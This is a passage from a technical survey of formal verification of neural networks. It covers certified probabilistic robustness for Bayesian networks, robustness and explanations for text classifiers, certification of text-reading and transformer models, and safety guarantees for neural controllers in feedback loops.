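They aimed for an error of at most 0.075, with at most a 7.5% chance of exceeding it. The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality requires 292 sampled networks for this. Each network has to be verified separately, so they recalculate the required number after every result. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 need fewer samples, so at most 181 networks are enough once the estimate is clearly above 0.9. For the one-weight example, this method would return a figure within 0.075 of 0.93, while the three boxes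 prove that the true value is at least 0.929. But the number of networks the sampling method needs doesn't depend on the number of weights.

Cardelli and colleagues applied the verifier, DeepGO, to one small feature of each digit because the computation it needs grows rapidly with the number of pixels. For whole images they replaced it with gradient-based attacks, which took about 120 seconds per image. A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe, so the whole-image results may overstate safety.

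Cardelli and colleagues compared three ways of approximating the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a long chain of weight samples and assumes nothing about the posterior's shape. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, usually a normal one. Monte Carlo dropout switches units off at random. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the probability of being robust fell gradually as the allowed change grew, but with dropout it jumped from 1 to 0, as it would for a single network. They suspect that dropout underestimates uncertainty, although the three methods were similarly accurate in this test.

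Kwiatkowska's group later applied this approach to networks that steer a car, and other researchers still use the two measures from this work. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), researchers attacked 100 sampled networks trained on breast cancer records, and the network with a standard normal prior had the most unsafe outcomes.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

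Robustness can also enter through the training rule. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, change the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that measures how well a weight setting fits the data. The new likelihood is

λ · (score of the correct label) + (1 − λ) · (lowest score of the correct label within distance ε)

Interval propagation gives a safe lower bound on the worst-case score. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that the new likelihood averages the scores for the original image and the worst case. One network gives the correct label a score of 0.9 on the original image and 0.3 in the worst case, and another gives 0.8 and 0.7. The standard likelihood is higher for the first network, but the new one is higher for the second, at 0.75 compared with 0.6. The posterior therefore gives more weight to robust networks.

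This produced the following certified accuracies, meaning the share of test images that the network provably labels correctly throughout the region:

| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | up to 75% |
| Clothing | 0.1 | up to 73% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1/255 | up to 50% |

With their new likelihood, Wicker and colleagues could certify a maximum radius twice as large as with the standard likelihood. Their definition of certified accuracy averages over a fixed number of sampled networks, so they can bound each network separately and need no weight boxes. A proof about those networks doesn't automatically carry over to a new sample. The new likelihood also changes what the posterior means, since weights that fit the data perfectly can now lose probability for being fragile.

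*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) takes the idea of reducing a random network to several ordinary ones and adapts it to variational autoencoders, which compress data into a random code and reconstruct the data from it.

### Bounding the worst cases

An average can hide a small share of dangerous outcomes. In the one-weight example, the average output at x = 0.9 is 0.9, well above the required 0.5. The lowest quarter of outputs still average 0.56, but the lowest 5% average only 0.34. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of outcomes, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average.

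Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate it by sampling both weights and altered inputs. Abate and Kwiatkowska are among the co-authors. For each sample they compute the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so a negative number means a correct answer. A theorem then limits how far the estimate can be from the true value. For a classifier of clothing photographs, they obtained these values, each with a margin of 0.1:

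| Change to the image | All outcomes | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 0.1 per pixel | −0.191 | 0.443 | 0.885 |
| Rotation of up to 15° | −0.119 | 0.525 | 0.964 |
| Contrast | −0.152 | 0.562 | 0.849 |

The network is right on average but confidently wrong in the worst quarter of cases. A digit classifier stayed below −0.98 in all of these columns, even with rotations of up to 45°.

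Halving the tail fraction α roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. With 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1, the digit task needed 2,520 samples for all outcomes, 9,835 for the worst half and 38,844 for the worst quarter.

Zhang and colleagues also compare their tool with BNN-DP, an earlier method that bounds a network's average output for every input in a region. On digits, the gap between BNN-DP's lower and upper bounds was 1.572, which is nearly uninformative for a quantity that ranges from −1 to 1. Their tool's gap was 0.1, and it took 4 seconds instead of 25. The results are not directly comparable, though, because BNN-DP's bounds hold for the worst input, which sampled inputs can miss, as in the preimage estimates.

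The term "probabilistic robustness" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Wicker and colleagues use it for probabilistic safety, but *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) explains that in other work it refers to the probability that a fixed network is robust on inputs drawn from some distribution. The review objects to that approach because real disturbances may not follow the assumed distribution. The same objection applies to sampled inputs here.

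### What the probability refers to

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so every certificate in this section applies to an approximation. Suppose variational inference gives the single weight a standard deviation of 0.3, but the true posterior has 0.4. The true probability of safety is then 0.87, so the certified 0.929 is too high. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would find the right posterior given unlimited time, but in practice it returns a finite list of networks, and the certificate covers only that list.

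Gaussian processes avoid part of this problem. These are distributions over functions whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and others worked out guarantees for them in 2018. A fully connected Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process if its layers are infinitely wide, but Cardelli and colleagues say there is no way to compute the error of treating a finite network as a Gaussian process.

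Even an exact posterior would describe uncertainty about the weights, not how often the system fails in use. If every training photograph shows a road in sunshine, the networks that the posterior makes plausible may all agree about a sign in snow and all be wrong. Like any proof of local robustness, a certified probability of 0.98 covers only small changes to one image. If the probabilistic safety on an image is 0.93, a single network sampled from the posterior has a 7% chance of having a weak spot near that image, and if that network is deployed, the weak spot is present every time it runs.

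Guarantees for new data need different tools and currently cover much simpler models. For example, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) gives bounds on a linear model's error on unseen data under attack. Wicker, Abate, Kwiatkowska and others have also extended the use of weight boxes to the repeated predictions that control requires.

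## Text classifiers: safe word changes and explanations with proofs

Kwiatkowska's group has also worked on networks that classify text, for example by labelling a film review positive or negative. The group aims to prove that the label stays the same when someone replaces a word with a synonym. This requires a measure of distance between words, which is harder to define than distance between pixel values.

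### From words to vectors

An embedding turns each word into a vector of d numbers, so a text of m words becomes m·d numbers. Training places words with similar uses close together, but which words count as similar depends on the embedding. GloVe, a widely used embedding, learns from which words occur together. It places "good" and "bad" near each other because they occur in the same contexts. An embedding trained together with a sentiment classifier keeps them apart.

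If each word in a 20-word review has ten alternatives, the review has 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, possible versions, too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore define a continuous region around each word's vector and prove that the label stays the same throughout it, including at points that don't correspond to any word.

### The safe radius of a text

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts the maximum safe radius from images to text. The user picks the words that may change, and the distance is how far their vectors move. Dividing the radius by the embedding's diameter, the largest distance possible, makes it easier to compare. A value above 1 means that no replacement of those words, even a nonsensical one, can change the label.

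The upper bound again comes from Monte Carlo tree search, now over word replacements. Each level of the tree replaces one more word. The search takes replacements from the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words, discards those that don't fit the sentence grammatically, and favours those that lower the network's confidence most.

The lower bound comes from linear relaxation. Two existing tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones, propagate a box around the changeable words through the network while the other words stay fixed. The largest box that provably keeps the label gives the bound.

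La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 networks, either three-layer convolutional networks or LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text word by word) with 256 hidden units. These are their averages for single-word replacements with a 50-dimensional GloVe embedding, as fractions of the diameter:

| Dataset | Longest text (words) | Lower bound | Words with a label-changing replacement | Upper bound |
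|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 100 | 0.018 | 5.1% | 0.951 |
| AG News | 49 | 0.005 | 10.8% | 0.898 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 25 | 0.007 | 37.4% | 0.646 |
| NEWS (short news items) | 14 | 0.001 | 34.0% | 0.679 |

The upper bounds are high mostly because the researchers entered the full diameter, which counts as 1, whenever the search found no replacement. For SST, the 62.6% of words without a replacement contribute 0.626 to the average of 0.646, so the successful replacements must have been only about 0.05 of the diameter away on average. The other three rows give similar figures. For words with a successful replacement, the true radius is probably much closer to the lower bounds than the last column suggests.

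The lower bound also depends heavily on the embedding. With an embedding trained for the task, the bound on SST fell from 0.278 at five dimensions to 0.002 at 100. With small embeddings, some words in IMDB reviews were provably safe against any replacement. Longer texts were generally more robust, probably because the decision depends on more words. LSTMs were most sensitive to changes in the first few words, which affect every later step, while convolutional networks showed no such pattern.

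Some replacements expose clear mistakes. One network switched its classification of "this is art paying homage to art" from positive to negative when "graffiti" replaced "art". Another reclassified a technology story as world news when "U.S." replaced "China", although the topic was the same.

### Why closeness is not sameness

A year later, two of the same researchers, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), argued in *The King is Naked* that the group's own measure was a poor fit for language, and gave three reasons.

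Most points near a word's vector are not words. If the network fails at one of them, the provable region shrinks, even though no real text could produce that input. Checking only real words within the distance, called discrete robustness, avoids this problem but not the other two.

Replacing individual words also covers few of the ways to say the same thing. A proof for "the movie was good" may extend to "the film was nice", but it does not extend to "an enjoyable thriller".

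Finally, a nearby word can have the opposite meaning. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding puts "good" at 0.70, "great" at 0.80 and "bad" at 0.65. Any region centered on "good" that is wide enough to include "great" also includes "bad", so a network that passes the test there must classify "good" and "bad" the same way.

Their alternative, semantic robustness, uses a linguistic rule instead of distance. A rule for negation, for example, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" and "it is false that the movie is good". The rule can change the correct label, and a person or a template supplies the label for each new text. A model is robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the generated texts is at most τ below its normal accuracy. Unlike the safe radius, semantic robustness is measured on test sentences, and a model can fail on some of them and still count as robust.

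La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained 20 networks of each of four types, and each network had about 40,000 parameters. All four types were about 90% accurate on ordinary film reviews. The table shows their accuracy on sentences generated from templates, where guessing between two labels would be right about half the time. It also includes BERT, a much larger language model pretrained on unlabelled text, for comparison.

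| Model | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40% | 47% | 51% |
| Convolutional | 40% | 50% | 47% |
| LSTM | 48% | 51% | 56% |
| Self-attention | 48% | 55% | 52% |
| BERT | 79% | 70% | 84–85% |

Training on extra examples of a phenomenon helped only some networks. LSTM accuracy rose to 64% on negation but fell to 48% on sarcasm. Training for robustness in the usual sense, with interval bounds on the embedding, brought no consistent gain. For fully connected networks, it lowered accuracy on mixed sentiment from 47% to 28%. Some of these comparisons are weak because results varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points in one case. The researchers suspect that BERT's lead comes more from pretraining than from depth, since a very deep LSTM reached only 58% on negation.

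La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, trained small networks called probes to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from the vectors that represent it. The vectors came from two simple embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec, and two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers replaced up to two words with synonyms that kept the grammar the same and recorded the worst result among several attempts. The probes' accuracy at finding the main word of a sentence fell by 44 to 61 percentage points. The pretrained models were about as fragile as the simple embeddings.

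The vectors had hardly moved. In RoBERTa's last layer, the cosine similarity between original and altered sentences was 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. A small change in the embedding therefore didn't guarantee that grammatical information was preserved. However, some of the loss may come from the probes, which were trained only on unaltered sentences. The synonyms were also imperfect, and one changed "Environment Canada", a government department, into "surround Canada".

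### The smallest set of words that fixes a prediction

The same methods can also explain a classifier's decision. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) look for a set of words that, if left unchanged, keeps the label the same however the other words change within certain limits.

Let F be the set of words in a text with embedding x, M the classifier, and B(w) the region in which the vector of word w may move. For a subset E of F, let B_E be the set of all inputs that keep the words in E unchanged and move every other word anywhere in its region. E is a robust explanation if

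M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E.

The whole text is always a robust explanation, so the definition also assigns each word w a cost C(w). An optimal robust explanation is a robust explanation with the lowest total cost. If all words have the same cost, it is the shortest one.

The region B(w) is usually the smallest box that contains the vectors of the k words closest to w. Without such limits, most explanations would have to include the whole text.

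Consider the review "Moving film, Rossi really shines". Suppose each word has a single value, and the classifier adds them up and answers "positive" if the sum is above 0:

| Word | Value | Lowest value in its region | Largest possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| film | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rossi | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| really | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| shines | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |

The sum is 3, so the review is positive. A set of words is a robust explanation if the drops of all the other words add up to less than 3. Fixing only "shines" isn't enough, because the other words can lower the sum by 4.5. With "moving" and "shines" fixed, the other words can lower it by at most 2, so the sum stays at 1 or more. No other pair works, so these two words are the shortest explanation.

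The explanation with the lowest total cost may not be the shortest. If "shines" has a cost of 5 and every other word has a cost of 1, the pair has a total cost of 6. The other four words have a total cost of only 4, and holding them fixed also guarantees the label, because changing "shines" alone can lower the score by only 2.5.

### Two ways to search

A 50-word text has about 10¹⁵ subsets of words, so La Malfa and colleagues use two algorithms that avoid listing them. Both repeatedly use a verifier, Marabou or Neurify, to check whether a candidate set is robust. If it isn't, the verifier returns a counterexample.

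The hitting-set algorithm learns from these counterexamples. If changing certain words flips the label, every robust explanation must include at least one of them. For the review, with equal costs, it might run as follows:

1. It starts with the empty set. Changing "moving" and "shines" flips the label, so the explanation needs one of them.
2. It tries "shines". Changing "moving" and "Rossi" flips the label, so the explanation also needs one of those.
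3. It tries "moving", which meets both conditions. Changing "Rossi" and "shines" flips the label, which adds a third condition.
4. No single word meets all three conditions. It tries "moving" and "shines", the verifier finds no counterexample, and the algorithm stops.

The result is optimal because every robust explanation has to meet all the conditions, and the algorithm always tries the lowest-cost set that meets them. Counterexamples that change few words are the most useful, since one that changed all five words would only rule out the empty set. The researchers therefore added a random search for attacks that change as few words as possible.

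The branch-and-bound algorithm looks for the largest set of words that can vary freely, and the remaining words form the explanation. In the review, letting "moving" vary lowers the worst-case sum to 0.5, and no other word can then vary. The same happens with "shines". If both stay fixed, the other three words can all vary, which leaves the same two-word explanation. The algorithm abandons any branch that can't beat the best set found so far, but it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

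For five short texts, La Malfa and colleagues give these times in seconds, with a limit of two hours:

| Text | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 88 | 9 | 48 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 115 | 10 | 0.4 |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | over 7,200 | 79 | 0.8 |
| A tweet about chores | over 7,200 | 1,521 | 0.4 |
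| A tweet asking for a reply | over 7,200 | 159 | 931 |

Neither algorithm is always faster, and the researchers picked these texts to show the benefit of the sparse attacks. Running time also rises steeply with the size of the region. When they widened the region from 0.01 to 0.1 around each vector, branch and bound took about 300 times as long on average.

The networks had between 1,300 and 18,000 parameters and only five numbers per word. The longest texts had 100 words.

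### Detecting bias and repairing other explanations

Suppose a reviewer's opinion shouldn't depend on an actor's name. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only such protected words, within their regions, can change the label. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one protected word. A single check can decide this by fixing every other word and letting the protected ones vary. In the example, "Rossi" can lower the sum only to 2, so the decision isn't biased. It would be biased if the region reached down to −3, because the sum could then fall to −0.5.

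The explanation for one real network's classification of a *Frida* review had to include an actor's name, but the region around that name covered its 375 nearest words, which may include words that express an opinion. The result therefore shows that the decision depends on the word at that position, but not that another actor's name would have changed it.

The method can also extend explanations from other tools, such as the popular Anchors, which finds words that have a high probability of keeping the prediction stable when the other words are randomly replaced. For fully connected networks on SST, Anchors' explanations had an average precision of 99.6%, but only 12.5% were robust in the strict sense. For convolutional networks, none were. Some failures may occur at points that correspond to no word, so they don't prove that a real sentence breaks the explanation. The researchers could find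 the fewest extra words that make an explanation robust by requiring the algorithm to keep Anchors' words.

### Reading text in photographs

Slight changes are easier to define when text is part of an image, as on a number plate. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) certifies networks that read such text. The whole predicted string must stay the same when every pixel can change by up to ε.

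They tested three designs. Two pass the image through an LSTM. One of these uses a CTC decoder, which merges repeated characters and removes blanks, and the other uses an attention decoder, which predicts one character after another. The third is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and predicts all the characters in parallel.

A transformer relies on attention, which replaces each vector with a weighted average over all positions. Softmax computes the weights, which add up to 1, but existing methods bounded each weight separately and ignored this constraint. Shao and colleagues instead compute the weight with the loosest range by subtracting the others from 1. With three weights, if one lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and another between 0.2 and 0.3, the third must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, even if its own bounds allowed anything from 0 to 0.6.

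They took the first 200 correctly read images from each of six datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the certified shares were:

| Design | Parameters | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with CTC decoder | about 500,000 | 97% | 73% | 40% | 49 s |
| LSTM with attention decoder | about 500,000 | 91% | 60% | 29% | 92 s |
| Vision transformer | about 700,000 | 97% | 71% | 55% | 14 s |

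The transformer scales better because a longer text doesn't add more steps, whereas the LSTM's bounds get looser with every character. The published version of the transformer is larger and could not be verified. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, only ε = 0.005 allows a change of a full grey level.

### Larger text models

All these networks are tiny by current standards, and the work above used BERT only in tests. Since then, researchers have tried to certify larger text models in two ways.

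Bound propagation needs tight bounds on attention, and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) both try to tighten them. It also needs a lot of memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 GB, before the verifier stores any bounds. Splitting the weights across two graphics processors reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. Splitting the computation as well halved the memory but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. The tests used fully connected and image networks.

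*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results on the pretrained text model BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT, and discusses what the larger GPT-2 would require. Its certificates concern attention heads, the parallel units that compute the weighted averages, rather than the final label. Using a ball of radius 0.002 around the input did not distinguish the two heads under study, but using a region built from paraphrases did. This result supports the objection to balls in *The King is Naked*.

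The other approach is sampling, which only requires running the model and so avoids these memory limits. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies a large language model against word replacements by generating 1,000 altered versions of each input. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence and, as with other smoothing methods of this kind, applies to the combined answer over many altered versions, not to a single run of the model. The sizes of models certified by the two approaches are therefore not comparable.

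### Paraphrase, added text and changed length

*S-GBT* (2026) states the usual guarantee precisely. Each word in a sentence may be kept or replaced by one of its k nearest neighbours in the embedding, and the label must stay the same for every combination. Because words are only replaced one for one, the guarantee does not cover paraphrases that reorder the sentence, or added or deleted words, however large k is.

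*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses a distance that counts insertions and deletions as well as replacements, so it allows for changes in length. But this distance doesn't track meaning either. Inserting "not " into a review takes four character edits and can reverse its verdict, while replacing "film" with "movie" takes five and leaves the meaning the same.

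## Neural controllers in a feedback loop

The proofs for images and text cover one decision at a time, which isn't enough for a controller in a feedback loop. Parker, Abate and Kwiatkowska have all worked on guarantees for whole runs, mostly by replacing the continuous system with a finite model that a program can check.

### From safe decisions to safe runs

Suppose a neural network controls a car that can only speed up or brake at 1 m/s², and the car is following another that moves at a constant 28 m/s. If the gap is 3 metres and the rear car is doing 32 m/s, braking is the right decision, and a verifier may well prove that the network brakes in every similar state. The cars still collide after 0.84 seconds, because the rear car needs a gap of 8 metres to lose its extra speed. The network should have braked earlier, in states that the proof doesn't cover.

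Bounds also get looser over a run, so the number of steps matters as much as the size of the network. If a verifier's estimate of where the system could be grows 20% wider at every step, it is 3.6 times as wide after 7 steps and about 9,100 times as wide after 50.

The usual requirement is on the reach-avoid probability, the chance of reaching a target within a given number of steps without first entering an unsafe set. Some of the work below covers only avoidance and gives an upper bound on the chance of entering the unsafe set.

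### Turning a trained policy into a finite model

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take a trained network and assume that the physics is known exactly. The randomness comes from faults. In their experiments, every action has a 20% chance of being carried out twice. From a single starting state the calculation is easy, since seven steps give at most 2⁷ = 128 different runs. The difficulty is covering infinitely many starting states at once. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, works as follows:

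1. Cover the starting states with boxes.
2. Split each box until the network picks the same action everywhere in each piece. To test for an action, MOSAIC adds a layer whose output is negative exactly when the network picks it, then bounds that output over the piece.
3. For each piece and each possible fault, compute a box that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat until the time limit, or until a box touches the failure states.
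5. Use PRISM to find the highest probability of failure in the resulting MDP.

The choices in this MDP are not the controller's actions. They stand for not knowing which piece of the box the true state is in, and taking the maximum covers the worst case. For every state s in a starting box ŝ, the guarantee is

Pr_s(failure within k steps) ≤ Prᵐᵃˣ_ŝ(failure within k steps).

Suppose a box has two pieces. In one, a doubled action leads to a box that touches the failure states, and in the other every outcome is safe. The bound for the whole box is 0.2. If MOSAIC splits the box and treats the pieces as separate starting regions, the safe piece gets a bound of 0.

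Bacci and Parker tested networks with three layers of 64 units on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a pole balanced on a cart, which has four. For 7 steps, the pendulum model had about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and took roughly 50 minutes. The cart model took 30 minutes.

### Policies that act at random

Many learned policies assign a probability to each action and then sample one. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the method to these policies. The probabilities vary between states within a region, so the finite model has to be an interval MDP.

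An optimisation program finds the highest and lowest raw score of each action over the region. Suppose there are two actions, the first with a score between 0 and 1 and the second with a score between −1 and 0. Softmax gives the first action a probability of at most 0.88, when the scores are 1 and −1, and at least 0.5, when both are 0. If this range is wider than a chosen threshold, the program samples 1,000 points in the region to find a good place to cut it. The range here is 0.38 wide, so the region would be cut with a threshold of 0.33 but not with 0.5.

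The bound is now the maximum over the possible pieces and over all probabilities within the ranges. These are some of the results, from a PC with four cores:

| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | Reuse of earlier regions | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 20 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 20 | Rectangles | No | 0.006 | 91 min |
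| Keeping a ball bouncing | 20 | Octagons | Yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Following a car | 7 | Octagons | Yes | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Following a car | 7 | Octagons | No | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.057 | 71 min |

"Reuse" means that if a new region lies inside an earlier one, the program uses the earlier one instead. This saves time but loses accuracy.

The sound bound of 0.63 for the ball comes entirely from the approximation, because the analysis with octagons proves that this policy never fails within 20 steps. Bacci and Parker compute no lower bound on the failure probability, so for the car and the pendulum we can't tell how much of the bound reflects real risk.

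The horizons are also short. The seven steps in the car task must cover less than about a second of driving, because the bound of 0.031 is supposed to hold for every starting state. Those states include the example with a 3-metre gap, from which a collision is certain after 0.84 seconds. Bacci and Parker say that these horizons were typically the longest they could check within three hours.

### Building the model from samples of the noise

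Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, start without a trained network and compute a controller from scratch. Their controller is a lookup table combined with a formula, so the network verifiers of the earlier sections play no part. They assume linear physics,

xₖ₊₁ = A·xₖ + B·uₖ + qₖ + wₖ,

where x is the state, u the control input, q a known disturbance and w random noise. They know A, B and q, but not the distribution of the noise.

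They divide the state space into regions and define one action per region, which is to aim for that region's centre. An action is available in a region only if every state there has an allowed input that would lead exactly to the target centre if there were no noise.

Suppose a drone moves along a line. In each step, an input u between −4 and 4 adds u to the velocity and u/2 to the position, on top of the distance the drone covers at its old velocity. One input can't set both position and velocity, so the method plans two steps together. Without noise, the inputs 3 and −1 take the drone from rest at position 0 to position 4 with velocity 2, and the inputs 2 and 0 take it to exactly the same state from rest at position 1. The same transition probabilities therefore apply to the whole region, so the approximation error doesn't grow with the number of steps, whereas it does grow when boxes spread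 forwards in time.

The noise determines where the drone lands. The program takes N recorded noise samples, adds each to the target point, and counts how many land in each region. It then uses a theorem from scenario optimisation, a method for making decisions from sampled data, to turn each count into a range that contains the true probability of landing there with confidence 1−β. If 25 of 100 samples land in a region and β is 0.01, the range is about 0.11 to 0.44. If 3,200 of 12,800 samples land there, it is about 0.23 to 0.27.

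PRISM then computes the robust policy for this interval MDP. If the computed probability is below the required threshold η, the program doubles the number of samples and tries again. With the chosen confidence, the resulting controller φ satisfies Pr^φ(reach-avoid within K steps) ≥ η. To fly the drone, the controller looks up the drone's current region, reads off the target, and calculates the input.

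The largest test had a drone with six state variables flying through simulated turbulence for 64 steps:

| | Drone | Two-room heating |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 4 |
| Regions | 25,515 | 35,721 |
| Transitions with 12,800 samples | 24 million | 218 million |
| Time for the round with 12,800 samples | 13 min | 39 min |

Finding the available actions for the drone took another 15 minutes, but had to be done only once. With 3,200 samples or more, Badings and colleagues could guarantee a success probability of 0.75. They simulated each controller 10,000 times, and the simulated success rate was never below the guarantee. When they replaced the probability ranges with the observed frequencies, PRISM computed a much higher success probability than the drone achieved.

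Two details weaken the 2021 guarantee. If no sample lands in a region, the program sets that region's probability to 0. By the theorem's formula, a region that none of 3,200 samples reached could still have a probability of about 0.4%, so the model may leave out a rare gust that blows the drone into an obstacle. The 99% confidence also applies to each transition separately, so with 24 million transitions, some ranges are likely to be wrong.

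The second problem can be fixed by requiring more confidence in each range. If each of the 24 million ranges held with a confidence of 1 − 4×10⁻¹⁰, all of them together would hold with 99% confidence, and the margin in the example with 12,800 samples would grow only from 0.019 to 0.029. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) extends the confidence to the whole model and allows an unlimited number of steps. It also merges states with similar probabilities of success, which makes the model smaller, and gives each merged state the lowest of these probabilities, which keeps the bound sound.

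Like any guarantee from samples, this one requires the noise samples to be independent and to match the noise in use. Real gusts often last longer than one time step, which breaks independence. The drone experiment shows how much matching the noise matters. With samples from low turbulence, the computed controller took a short, narrow path between the obstacles, and with samples from high turbulence it took a longer, safer one. An engineer who sampled only on calm days would get the narrow path, and its guarantee wouldn't apply in a storm.

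### When the model of the world is learned

If the physics is unknown as well, one can learn it. In their work on reach-avoid probabilities, Wicker and colleagues fit a Bayesian neural network to recorded transitions and use it as the model:

xₖ = fʷ(xₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₁) + noise, with the weights w drawn from the posterior.

Repeated predictions are much harder to bound than single ones. After one step the state is no longer a point but a distribution with no simple formula, and it becomes the network's input for the next step. Wicker and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the target. Let Vₖ(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k of N:

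- V_N(x) is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere.
- For k < N, Vₖ(x) is 1 in the target, 0 in an unsafe state, and otherwise the average of Vₖ₊₁ over the possible next states.

They then divide the state space into cells and compute a lower bound Kₖ(q) for each cell q. In the simplest version, the program picks a value v and collects weight boxes, as in the group's earlier certificates. It keeps a box if its networks take every state in q to cells whose bound at the next step is at least v, for all noise up to a set size. Then

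Kₖ(q) = v · ηⁿ · (posterior probability of the boxes kept),

where n is the number of state variables and η the probability that the noise in one variable stays within the set size. In the experiments, n is 4 and η is 0.99, so ηⁿ is about 0.961. If 95% of the posterior takes a cell next to the target into it, that cell's bound is 1 × 0.961 × 0.95 = 0.913. A cell one step further away, again with 95%, gets 0.913 × 0.961 × 0.95 = 0.833.

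The same recursion can produce a controller. For every cell and time step, the program tries 100 forces and keeps the one with the highest bound. If there are too many actions to try, Wicker and colleagues instead train one small network per time step to steer towards cells with high bounds.

Their test was a point mass that had to get around obstacles within 50 steps, with a learned model of 50 hidden units. Certification took 6 hours on 90 logical processor cores and synthesis took 8. "Learned" policies come from ordinary reward-based training, and "synthesised" ones from the recursion:

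| Obstacle layout | Policy | Success in simulation | Average lower bound | Cells with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 79% | 0.212 | 64% |
| One obstacle | Synthesised | 94% | 0.789 | 81% |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 81% | 0.192 | 48% |
| Three obstacles | Synthesised | 94% | 0.597 | 62% |
| Zigzag | Learned | 82% | 0.189 | 19% |
| Zigzag | Synthesised | 100% | 0.710 | 91% |

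The synthesised policies performed better in simulation and were easier to certify. The bounds are averages over all cells, but the simulated runs that Wicker and colleagues plot start from a single state, so the gap between the two columns doesn't measure how loose the bounds are.

Some of the averages don't fit the stated settings. The formula limits the bound to at most 0.961 for any cell outside the target. But for the synthesised policy with one obstacle, the average over cells with a positive bound is 0.789/0.808, or 0.976. Either cells inside the target, which count as 1, make up a large part of the average, or the program used a different noise allowance. Someone could check which by examining the public code.

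A deeper problem is that the model draws new weights at every step, although the real world follows one fixed set of laws. Suppose the posterior consists of two equally likely networks, one in which the robot drifts a metre left at every step and one in which it drifts a metre right. There is a ditch three metres away on each side. If the model redraws the network at every step, the drifts usually partly cancel out, and the robot is in a ditch after three steps with probability 0.25. In the real world the drift always goes the same way, so the robot is certain to be in a ditch after three steps. A lower bound on the probability of success computed with redrawn weights can therefore be far too high for the real system.

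Overconfident models can also get better certificates. For the learned policy with one obstacle, the average bound was 0.399 with variational inference, which tends to underestimate uncertainty, and 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The two methods gave similar bounds for the synthesised policies. In a separate test with 12 units per layer, the average bound fell from 0.811 with one layer to 0.621 with three. Drawing more samples raised the three-layer bound to 0.867 but took 1.5 times as long.

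### Environments that vary

All these methods assume a single environment. A delivery drone flies in different wind every day, and even ten thousand gusts recorded on one day describe only that day's wind, so engineers need to sample days as well as gusts. If they fix a policy and then find that it meets its requirement on all of 44 randomly chosen days, they can say with 99% confidence that it does so on at least 90% of days. In practice they also have to estimate each day's probabilities from limited data, which adds more uncertainty.

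In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), Schnitzer, Abate and Parker study this kind of problem, where unknown parameters such as wind strength determine the transition probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues continue this work with their 2026 method, mentioned earlier, for learning models with shared parameters.

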